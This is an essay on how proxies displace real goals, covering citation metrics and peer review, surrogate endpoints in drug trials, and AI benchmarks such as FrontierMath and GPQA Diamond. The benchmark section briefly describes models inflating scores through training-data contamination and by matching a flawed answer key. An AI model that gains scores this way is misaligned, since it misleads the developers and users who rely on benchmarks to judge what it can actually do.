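Paper mills, which sell fake papers or places on author lists, are a clearer case of exploitation. Social Science Space's *Stop buying cobras* (2024) describes a company in Latvia that advertises more than 12,650 published articles since 2012. Its customers are often young, overworked researchers who need publications to get or keep a job. Some of the fake papers end up in the systematic reviews that inform clinical guidelines, so the harm can reach patients.

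Watve goes further, arguing that proxies can replace the goal altogether. His example is type 2 diabetes, where he sees papers, grants and lifetime achievement awards but no success in preventing the disease or reducing deaths. This is too sweeping, because in the EMPA-REG OUTCOME trial (2015) the drug empagliflozin cut deaths by about a third among people with type 2 diabetes and heart disease. Watve also cites research in which papers became less "disruptive" over time, but Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attribute that decline largely to papers whose references were missing from the database.

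### The case against relying on peer review

The obvious alternative to counting citations is to ask experts to read the work, but this takes a lot of time and money. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimated that referees spent more than 100 million hours reviewing papers for journals in 2020. The UK's last national research assessment, in 2021, cost an estimated £471 million.

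Experts can also favour people they know or admire. In *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997), Wennerås and Wold studied fellowship applications to the Swedish Medical Research Council. Women needed to be about two and a half times as productive as men to receive the same competence score, and applicants with ties to a committee member scored higher even though that member did not take part in the scoring. Wennerås and Wold detected these biases partly by comparing the scores with a crude metric, the impact factors of the journals where applicants had published.

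In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber and colleagues sent one finance paper to several hundred reviewers and varied which author was named. Of the reviewers who saw only the name of a little-known researcher, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 23% of those who saw only the name of his coauthor, a Nobel laureate.

Even without favouritism, whether a paper is accepted may depend on who happens to review it. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, measured this twice by having two independent committees judge the same papers. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

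| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but a different set of reviewers would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2021 figure also slightly understates disagreement, because it counts as agreement 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, it rises to about 27%. On the other hand, many papers were borderline. Disagreement falls to 16.0% if a marginal acceptance is counted as agreeing with a rejection, and a marginal rejection as agreeing with an ordinary acceptance.

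Experts agreed least about the best work. In 2021 the two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. This disagreement matters for prizes and elite jobs, where assessors also have to pick out the best work. Even coauthors disagreed about a third of the time when they ranked their joint papers by scientific contribution.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores in 2014, after correcting for how generous each reviewer was, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. They also followed the papers for seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and later citations was 0.05, which was not significant. Among rejected papers that eventually appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the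 reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. That is plausible, but it judges the reviewers by citations, whose validity as a measure is in dispute because an excellent paper may be rarely cited.

The inconsistency of reviewers does not prove that metrics are better. Cortes and Lawrence observe that two committees that chose papers by counting references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Consistent errors may even be worse, because the same kind of paper would be rejected every time, whereas inconsistent reviewers might accept an unusual paper at the next conference.

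The earlier comparisons of formulas with experts do not settle how to assess research, because they relied on outcomes that both sides accepted. A sensible compromise is to use rough indicators to shorten a long list and then have several people read the work of the remaining candidates. More readers would make the scores more consistent. Average scores from the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 correlated at 0.59, and by a standard formula, averages from panels twice as large would correlate at about 0.74, although the larger panels would take twice as much of the reviewers' time.

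### Attempts to put judgment back

Reformers have tried to make assessment depend less on citation metrics and more on the quality of the research. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), drafted by a group of editors and publishers in 2012, asks institutions not to use impact factors to judge individual papers or scientists, or to make decisions about hiring, promotion and funding. More than 20,000 people and organisations have signed it. The Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment (2022) goes further. Its signatories, which can join the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), commit to basing assessment mainly on qualitative judgment, with peer review as the central method and metrics as support, and to abandoning inappropriate uses of the impact factor and h-index.

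Signing is easier than changing how a committee behaves, since a committee that no longer mentions impact factors can still be impressed by the name *Nature* on a publication list. Some scientists also oppose the change. When Utrecht University announced in 2021 that it would stop using the impact factor in hiring and promotion, more than 150 Dutch academics signed a letter of protest, arguing that decisions would become more arbitrary. The NeurIPS results give their argument some support.

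Narrative CVs are meant to give committees better information about applicants. UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, asks applicants to describe their contributions to knowledge, to the development of other people, to the research community and to society. Committees can then consider work such as mentoring and building shared software, which citation counts mostly miss. But the format also rewards good writing, and readers cannot easily check or compare the claims. Most of the published evidence consists of opinions from applicants and reviewers, which cannot show whether committees now choose better researchers. A funder could test this by randomly assigning panels to see either narrative or traditional CVs for the same applicants, then following what those applicants go on to do.

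The UK has the largest body of evidence on whether metrics could replace judgment. In its Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels grade research from every university, and the results guide about £2 billion of public funding a year, according to REF 2029 (2026). *The Metric Tide* (2015), an independent review led by James Wilsdon, compared the grades that panels gave individual publications in the 2014 REF with 15 indicators, including citation counts. The indicators gave significantly different results from the panels, and the review concluded that metrics could not replace peer review.

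In *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF*, Traag and Waltman (2019) argued that metrics and peer review should be compared at the level of institutions, because the REF exists to fund institutions. Much of the error in single papers' citation counts averages out across a department. At that level, they found that citation metrics agreed well with the REF's peer review panels in some fields, including physics and clinical medicine, but not in others. A funder that only wants to divide money among physics departments could therefore reasonably consider using citations, but the same figures would be much less reliable for choosing between two physicists. If the money depended on citations alone, departments would also have a stronger reason to pursue citations, so the agreement might not last.

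### Culture and environment in REF 2029

The next exercise, REF 2029, raises the question of how to assess something that has no obvious number at all. In 2023, the UK HE funding bodies' *Research Excellence Framework 2029* gave 25% of the overall score to "people, culture and environment", which includes how well universities support their researchers. The element it replaced had counted for 15% in 2021. The initial plan was for a tightly defined template resembling a questionnaire, with a focus on "demonstrable outcomes" and less work for universities and panels, as Haldane (2026) recalls in *Does the final shape of REF 2029 answer its culture critics?*

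In December 2025, after a pilot and a pause, the funders renamed the element "Strategy, People and Research Environment" and reduced its weight in REF 2029 to 20%. The weight of research outputs rose to 55%, and impact stayed at 25%. The funders said they had listened to universities and considered the pilot's results, and that a high degree of change would add to the burden on universities. They denied that culture had been dropped from REF 2029 and said the new name made their expectations clearer.

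The final design moved away from easily compared indicators, although the smaller weight and the loss of the word "culture" might look like pruning. Haldane reports that universities will write 10,000-word statements for both the institution and each subject unit, which will give panels far more to read than a completed questionnaire. According to the British International Studies Association (BISA), the institution's statement will count for 12% of the overall score and the unit's for 8%. The element still counts for more than its predecessor did in 2021.

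Long statements do not remove the pressure to perform for the assessor. Braganza's definition of a proxy includes expert judgment whenever it produces a competitive ranking. A university can also hire skilled writers more easily than it can change how its laboratories treat junior staff. The final REF guidance, published in November 2026, still emphasises learning and reflection, but Stroobants and Theunissen (2026), in *In the final REF guidance, the devil is not in the detail*, question whether the definitions that panels use to award grades will reward them. If a frank account of a failed mentoring scheme scores lower than a polished account of a successful one, universities will soon stop writing frank accounts.

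Universities have until November 2028 to submit, so the funders have time to plan a check on the panels' judgment. They could give a sample of the statements to two independent panels, as NeurIPS did with its papers, and compare the grades before any money depends on them.

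## Drug development: from patients' health to targets and biomarkers

Medicine, unlike research assessment, has an outcome that nearly everyone accepts. A good drug helps people live longer or feel better, and researchers can test for this by giving the drug to one randomly chosen group of patients and a placebo to another. But such trials can take years and thousands of patients, and a company may have a million molecules to choose from. Developers therefore use proxies to choose a molecule, and often use other proxies when they test it in patients.

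### From the patient to a protein

For a drug against heart disease, the chain of proxies could look like this:

| What developers judge | In the case of heart disease |
|---|---|
| Patients' health | Fewer heart attacks and deaths |
| A disease model | Less fat in the arteries of rabbits on a high-cholesterol diet |
| One protein, the "target" | Less activity of CETP, which moves cholesterol between particles in the blood |
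| Binding | How tightly a molecule attaches to CETP in a test tube |

Each step down the table is faster, cheaper and easier to report than the one above it. A laboratory can test hundreds of thousands of molecules for binding and rank them on one scale. Each step also adds an assumption, for example that rabbits' arteries respond as human arteries do, or that blocking CETP has no other important effects.

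A drug can hit its target and improve biomarkers without improving patients' health, as Pfizer's torcetrapib did. Barter and colleagues (2007) tested it on 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*. The drug blocked the protein CETP as intended, raising HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by 72% and lowering LDL, the "bad" kind, by 25%. But 93 people died in the torcetrapib group, compared with 59 in the comparison group. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which later CETP blockers did not, so at least part of the harm probably came from effects other than blocking CETP.

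In target-based discovery, researchers start from one protein and choose molecules by how they act on it. The alternative, phenotypic discovery, starts from what molecules do to cells, animals or people, whether or not anyone knows which protein is responsible.

In another commentary on John and colleagues' article, Sadri and Paknezhad argue that target-based discovery is a case of proxy failure. Earlier drug researchers such as Paul Ehrlich, Gertrude Elion and James Black also used what they knew about proteins, but they made their final choices by observing effects on living things. How well a molecule binds to its target gradually replaced those observations as the basis for choosing and refining molecules. Developers of antipsychotics, for example, select candidates largely by how well they bind to particular dopamine receptors.

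If this history is right, it fits the wide definition of pruning better than the Eyes Test does, because developers had the fuller evidence and stopped relying on it. Targets are attractive partly because they make a drug program easier to explain. The essay *Measuring Drug Target Success* warns that anyone who tries to advance a drug without a proposed mechanism will lose all credibility, even though drugs often turn out to work through a different mechanism.

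However, developers still have to consider patients' health, because regulators require trials in people. Those trials showed that torcetrapib was harmful before it went on sale. The more likely harm from judging molecules by binding is that companies spend money on drugs that fail late and overlook others that would have worked.

### The dispute over where drugs came from

*Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (Sadri, 2023) traced the origins of all approved drugs through about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years. Only 9.4% of small-molecule drugs, the group that includes most ordinary pills, came from target-based tests. Sadri adds that even these drugs work through many proteins besides the intended one.

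The 9.4% figure makes the method look weaker than it is, because it includes drugs from long before target-based discovery existed and leaves out biologics such as antibodies, which developers often design to hit a known target.

Other researchers have counted only recent "first-in-class" drugs, which work in a way that no earlier drug did. *Complementary Approaches to Existing Target Based Drug Discovery* compares two such counts. In the first, for 1999 to 2008, 28 drugs came from phenotypic screening and 17 from target-based work. In the second, by Novartis scientists for 1999 to 2013, only eight came from phenotypic screening and 78 from target-based work, including 33 biologics.

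New approvals explain some of the rise in target-based drugs, but they cannot explain the fall in drugs credited to phenotypic screening from 28 to eight, because the second period includes the whole of the first. The difference must come largely from how the researchers classified the drugs. The Novartis team credited a drug to phenotypic screening only if someone had tested a large number of compounds without a target in mind. They put another 25 drugs, which began with a compound whose effects were already known, in a separate category.

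The Novartis team also pointed out that target-based drugs took a median of 20 years to get from the first published idea to approval. The necessary technology arrived around 1985, so most of the resulting drugs could not have reached patients before about 2005. The team concluded that the target-based method was succeeding.

These counts don't measure efficiency, because they leave out the failed projects. If 1,000 target-based projects produce 20 drugs and 100 phenotypic projects produce five, target-based projects supply 80% of the drugs but succeed only 2% of the time, compared with 5% for phenotypic projects. To settle the argument, someone would have to follow projects of both kinds from the start and record what they cost.

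Defenders can also reply that the problem is choosing the wrong proteins. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drug programmes were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics linked the target to the disease. Imatinib, which blocks the abnormal protein that drives chronic myeloid leukaemia, shows how well a target can work when it causes the disease. Phenotypic tests also rely on proxies, because they use a dish of cells or a sick mouse in place of a patient.

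### What makes a surrogate valid

When a drug reaches human trials, researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer or feel better. According to *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines this as a marker that predicts clinical benefit but does not itself measure it. The marker must be "known to predict" benefit for full approval, but only "reasonably likely" to predict it for a faster, more provisional approval.

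The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a much stricter standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A valid surrogate is one for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must capture the treatment's whole effect:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

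Suppose the surrogate is blood pressure and the outcome is death. Once we know that a patient's blood pressure is 130, learning whether the patient took the drug or a placebo should tell us nothing more about the risk of dying. In effect, the drug may change the outcome only by changing the surrogate. A second route breaks the condition:

drug → lower blood pressure → 10 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients

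drug → damage to the liver → 15 more deaths per 1,000 patients

This imaginary drug causes five extra deaths per 1,000 patients, yet it would look like a success in a trial that measured only blood pressure. Blood pressure could predict death well among untreated people and still mislead us about this drug. Fleming and DeMets (1996) made the general point in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that a marker can correlate with an outcome without being a valid substitute for it.

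Prentice's condition is hard to verify. To check it, researchers need the outcome data they hoped to avoid collecting. Comparing only patients who reached the same blood pressure also undoes the benefit of random assignment, because people who needed a drug to reach 130 may have been sicker to begin with. And a surrogate that meets the condition for one drug may fail it for another with different side effects.

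A more practical test is to plot each trial's effect on the surrogate against its effect on survival and calculate the correlation, R. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for R is at least 0.85, as *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* explains. If the upper bound is 0.70 or less, the institute considers the surrogate invalid.

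### CAST: steadier heartbeats and more deaths

People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives.

Patients first tried the drugs to see whether one of them suppressed their irregular beats. Researchers then randomly assigned only those who responded to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo, so everyone in the main comparison had already improved on the surrogate measure. The researchers were confident enough of a benefit that they originally planned a one-sided test, which would not look for harm.

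*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported the results for two of the drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from heart rhythm problems, probably because the drugs slow electrical signals in the heart and can set off dangerous new rhythms in damaged muscle.

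The trial shows harm unusually clearly because researchers assigned the drugs at random and counted deaths. Ordinary practice had not revealed the danger because a doctor who saw a patient's heartbeat become regular before the patient died could easily blame the original heart disease.

### ACCORD: how low should blood sugar go?

In CAST, the drugs themselves were dangerous. The ACCORD trial, reported in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (2008), instead tested how aggressively doctors should lower HbA1c. HbA1c is the percentage of a blood protein with sugar attached, and it reflects average blood sugar over two or three months. People with diabetes who have lower HbA1c tend to have fewer complications.

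The researchers randomly assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to an intensive or a standard treatment goal. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0% in the intensive group and 7.0% to 7.9% in the standard group. Both groups could use the same kinds of drugs. Within a year, median HbA1c had fallen from 8.1% to 6.4% in the intensive group and to 7.5% in the standard group.

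The researchers stopped the intensive treatment after an average of three and a half years, because 257 people in that group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group (5.0% against 4.0%). Heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease, taken together, were slightly less common in the intensive group, but the difference could have been due to chance. Severe low blood sugar and large weight gains were more common in the intensive group.

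The evidence of harm in ACCORD is weaker than in CAST. The estimated increase in the risk of death was 22% (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%). The ADVANCE trial (2008), with 11,140 patients, reached a similar HbA1c without increasing deaths, but lowered it more gradually. Riddle and colleagues (2010) later found that the extra deaths in ACCORD were concentrated among intensively treated patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7%. Low blood sugar alone therefore does not explain the result. Something about the effort to reach the goal may have caused the harm, which would make this a closed failure.

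HbA1c can also understate a drug's value. Empagliflozin lowered HbA1c only modestly, so a regulator that judged it by blood sugar alone would have missed its greatest benefit, the reduction in deaths in EMPA-REG OUTCOME. The drug's maker ran that trial because in 2008 the FDA had begun to ask makers of new diabetes drugs for evidence about heart disease.

### The record of accelerated approval in cancer

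The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis, according to its *Project Confirm*. Under it, a company may sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If that trial fails, the company may withdraw the drug for that use, or the FDA may do so after a public hearing.

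Most of these approvals have been for cancer drugs, usually on the basis of the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink substantially or disappear. Tumours rarely shrink by themselves, so researchers can measure this in a small trial without a comparison group. To find out whether the drug helps patients live longer, they need to know how long similar patients live without it.

Zepzelca, a drug for small cell lung cancer, gained accelerated approval in 2020 after tumours shrank in about a third of 105 patients. Its confirmatory trial did not show that patients lived longer, and the FDA withdrew the accelerated approval on 30 September 2026 (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Doctors can still use Zepzelca with another drug as maintenance treatment, a use the FDA approved separately in 2025.

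*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025), the most recent large study of results, covers 90 uses of cancer drugs that gained accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 earlier uses for more than five years and also counted better quality of life as a benefit. For comparison, *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* also includes regular approvals.

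| Study | Approved uses | Benefit shown | Tested, no benefit shown | Not yet known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naci and colleagues | 90 accelerated | 30% (survival) | 33% | 37% |
| Liu and colleagues | 46 accelerated | 43% (survival or quality of life) | 41% | 15% |
| *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* | 392 of all kinds | 32% (survival) | 28% | 33%, and 7% withdrawn |

A drug may be useful even if its trial doesn't show longer survival. Patients in the comparison group often receive the new drug once their cancer grows, which makes the two groups' survival more alike. Some drugs may also help people feel better without extending their lives, but researchers often have no way to tell. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, looked at 102 cancer drug uses that the FDA had moved from accelerated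 to regular approval. Survival improved in 34 of the confirmatory trials. Only 35 reported on quality of life, which improved in 14 of them.

The FDA also accepts surrogates in confirmatory trials. Liu and colleagues examined 48 conversions to regular approval and found that 29 relied on surrogates, most often on how long patients lived without their cancer growing. A confirmatory trial may then show only that the drug improves another proxy.

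Cancer drug approvals in general now rely less on survival. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 approvals. The share based mainly on survival fell from 40% in 2006–2010 to 18.7% in 2021–2025, while the share based on response rate rose from 10% to 42.6%. This looks like pruning over time, although part of the change may reflect new drugs for rare genetic types of cancer, where large trials are difficult. Many of these drugs received regular approval straight away, which does not require the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval does.

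### Tighter rules for confirmatory trials

The original system was prone to delay because a company already selling its drug had less reason to hurry the confirmatory trial. Patients may also refuse to join a trial in which they might not receive a drug their doctor can already prescribe. In 21 of the 102 cases that Tibau and colleagues studied, the confirmatory trial had not started when the FDA granted accelerated approval. Those drugs took a median of 5.6 years to gain regular approval, compared with 2.8 years for the others.

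In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval. The agency proposed how to interpret "under way" in a draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). According to Targeted Oncology's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Confirmatory Trials for Accelerated Approvals*, the trial should have a target completion date, show progress and have begun enrolling patients.

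In another draft, from August 2025, the FDA (2025) recommends that randomised cancer trials assess survival as a safety measure, with the analysis planned in advance. This is a useful compromise because a trial can still use a surrogate to look for benefit while researchers count deaths to check for the kind of harm that CAST revealed. The agency is also considering new surrogates. The FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents* lists a January 2026 draft on approving drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, partly by whether sensitive tests still detect cancer cells.

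### Why HIV viral load held up

HIV researchers eventually found a much better surrogate, but they first relied on counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. In the Concorde trial (1994), 1,749 infected people without symptoms took the drug zidovudine either immediately or later. Immediate treatment kept CD4 counts higher, but after three years 92% of that group were alive, compared with 94% of those who had waited.

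Viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood, is closer to the cause of the disease. *Prognosis in HIV-1 Infection Predicted by the Quantity of Virus in Plasma* (Mellors et al., 1996) showed that people with more virus developed AIDS and died sooner. This made viral load a good predictor, but the finding did not yet show that lowering viral load with drugs would help.

The missing evidence came from treatment trials. Hammer and colleagues (1997) gave 1,156 patients two HIV drugs and randomly assigned half to receive a third, indinavir. The third drug reduced viral load much further, and 6% of those who took it developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of the others. FDA scientists then compared results across many trials and found that larger and longer-lasting falls in viral load were associated with less disease. The agency came to accept viral load as a basis for regular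 approval.

Three things made this validation possible. The virus drives the disease, so most of a drug's benefit has to come from suppressing it. Drugs that attack the virus in different ways gave similar results, so the link was less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one drug. And untreated AIDS killed people quickly enough for researchers to collect outcomes within a few years.

Even so, viral load does not strictly meet Prentice's condition. A meta-analysis by the HIV Surrogate Marker Collaborative Group (2000) found that treatments with similar short-term changes in viral load could differ in their effects on AIDS and death. An HIV drug can also damage the liver or heart while suppressing the virus, so doctors must still monitor side effects. Many other surrogates have much less support. A 2024 study in *JAMA* examined 37 markers for diseases other than cancer and found that most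 lacked strong evidence from published meta-analyses, according to Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty*.

### What waiting would cost

People with a fatal disease may die before researchers finish measuring survival. Suppose a drug adds six months of life on average and 10,000 people a year could take it. Delaying it by one year would then deprive patients of 5,000 years of life in total.

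Naci and colleagues estimated how much early access to cancer drugs benefited people on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. About 179,000 of them received drugs under accelerated approval, and together they gained some 76,000 years of life by 2022. But 68% of the gain came from three drug uses, in melanoma and lung cancer. Almost half of the patients took drugs for uses that showed no survival benefit. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

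*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture, with better outcomes for most of the drugs studied than for existing treatments. Three of the four authors work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs. The evidence comes from ordinary care, where patients who receive a new drug may differ from those who do not.

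How much time surrogates save is also uncertain. The FDA says accelerated approval has brought cancer drugs to patients a median of 3.1 years earlier. Tibau and colleagues found the same median gap between accelerated and regular approval. But companies would probably finish their trials sooner if they could not sell the drug before finishing them. Chen and colleagues (2019) estimated that using surrogates instead of survival shortens cancer trials by only about 11 months.

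Patients want more than fast approval. *Study: Patients favor accelerated approval for oncology drugs without alternatives* (Craven, 2026) describes a study in which people with breast cancer found uncertain evidence most acceptable when no other treatment existed. Most participants preferred drugs that extended life while preserving its quality, and said they would wait for them.

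## AI benchmarks: from a broad ability to one number

Drug researchers can count deaths, but nobody can test as directly whether a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can reason. Developers and customers rely instead on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Companies usually publish benchmark scores with each new model, and websites soon rank it against its competitors.

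### From "can it reason?" to first place

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. The research organisation Epoch AI built it with expert mathematicians, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the current version. Turning the question of whether a model can reason into a rank on this benchmark takes six choices, and each leaves something out.

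| Step | Choice | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Mathematical reasoning | Reasoning about law, people or everyday plans |
| Task | Find the answer to a problem that already has one | Proving theorems and deciding which questions are worth asking |
| Items | 338 problems from most major branches of mathematics | Problems whose answers a computer cannot easily check |
| Scorer | 1 point for a correct final answer, 0 for anything else | The reasoning, and any partial progress |
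| Average | The percentage of problems solved | Which problems the model solved, and how hard they were |
| Order | Models sorted by percentage | The size of the gaps and the margin of error |

Convenience influenced several of these choices. Epoch AI's *AI in math* explains that few subjects test AI reasoning as clearly as mathematics, partly because computers can verify the answers. Automatic checking favours problems whose answer is a number, a matrix or something similar. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, competitions that ask for such answers usually require quite different skills from those needed in proof competitions or in mathematicians' work.

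The scoring leaves out even more. A model submits its answer as a short computer program. It is also told to explain its reasoning, but only the program's output is scored. A lucky guess therefore scores as high as a flawless argument, and a slip in the last line of a good argument reduces its score to zero.

The average gives undergraduate problems the same weight as problems for advanced graduate students. Epoch AI reports scores on the hardest, research-level problems separately as Tier 4. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Tier 4 has only 41 unpublished problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points and the standard error is about five points. The one-point difference is too small to show that research-level problems are easier for the model.

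Ranking makes small differences look larger. Suppose one model solves 248 of the 285 unpublished problems in the main set and another solves 245. The models score 87% and 86% and could easily swap places on a different set of equally hard problems, but the leaderboard still puts one above the other.

Readers then have to infer the broad ability from the score. When the best of several early models solved less than 2% of the problems, Scientific American described this as "showing these LLMs lacked the ability to reason". But problems that take experts hours cannot show how well a model reasons about easier ones. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the ends of a benchmark's scale, 0% and 100%, do not correspond to complete inability and total mastery.

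Epoch AI publishes the instructions, scoring rule and 12 of the problems for FrontierMath, so anyone can look up what the benchmark covers. Most of the pruning happens when others repeat the score without those details.

### General tests made from convenient data

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about this in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum supposed to contain everything in the world. He finds rooms such as "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", and finally a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

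Raji and colleagues argued that two leading benchmarks resembled this museum: ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. Researchers treated high scores on them as progress towards general visual or language understanding. That interpretation would be fair only if the creators had chosen the tasks systematically or from a theory of those abilities, but the tasks looked like "samples of convenience", assembled from whatever data the teams could easily get.

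Researchers had not always claimed that benchmarks measured such broad abilities. In the 1980s, IBM and the US defence research agency DARPA promoted shared tests for speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors trained their systems on the same public data, and a neutral referee scored the results. Researchers could test an idea every hour instead of twice a year, and it was harder to impress people with a theory that did not work. The tests were also close to the practical goal, since a system that accurately transcribes recorded speech is already useful.

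Later researchers kept the shared data and the single score but tested for a general ability instead of a practical job. They could no longer check whether the test matched the work people wanted done. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who complained that many researchers had competed to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

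Raji and colleagues argue from two main examples and do not measure how common the problem is. They still consider benchmarks useful for comparing methods on a well-defined task.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the problem on a much larger scale. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out the off-topic ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. For each paper, an expert answered a fixed set of questions about how the benchmark's creators had defined the ability, chosen the tasks, scored the answers and justified their conclusions.

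| What the creators did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Used a definition that is widely agreed | about 41% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Chose at least some tasks because the data were easy to get | 39.3% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact matching | 81.3% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
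| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Convenient data can subtly distort a test. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, an American school competition that does not allow calculators. Its creators choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on AIME does not predict how well it would handle larger numbers. The lack of statistical tests also matters, because without them readers cannot tell whether a lead of three problems reflects a real difference or chance.

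Murphy and Hall's objection to the review of the Eyes Test also applies here, since a benchmark may be valid even if its creators never explained why. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them coded. The benchmark review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, including some of the most influential.

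Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark creators should define the ability they want to measure, test only that ability, choose representative tasks and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also guard against contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data. They should compare models statistically, study the models' errors and justify the link between the tasks and the ability.

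They try out this advice on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but models have scored much lower on new questions of the same kind, so contamination has probably inflated the results. Some people have also treated GSM8K as a test of general logical reasoning, which goes beyond what it covers.

### Wrong scores and overstated conclusions

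These two problems with GSM8K need different remedies. If contamination has inflated a score, the score is wrong even as a measure of school mathematics, and testing with new questions can correct it. If people use an accurate score as evidence of general reasoning, they need either other tests or a more modest conclusion, because new questions of the same kind will not help.

Scores on FrontierMath were wrong for more than a year. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Every model's score rose, but the ranking stayed much the same. The old version was therefore better at ranking models than at measuring how many problems they could solve.

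OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which could give its models an unfair advantage. Claude Fable 5 still took first place from OpenAI in June.

Errors also limit how long a benchmark remains useful. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that expert reviewers marked seven of them as unreliable. If the official answers to all seven are wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would be marked right on only 191, or 96.5%. By October 2026 the top model had scored 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, and at that level a model could gain points by giving the same wrong answers as the key.

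A benchmark with no errors can still cover too little of the ability it is meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a test may give the same score every time while systematically missing part of that ability.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

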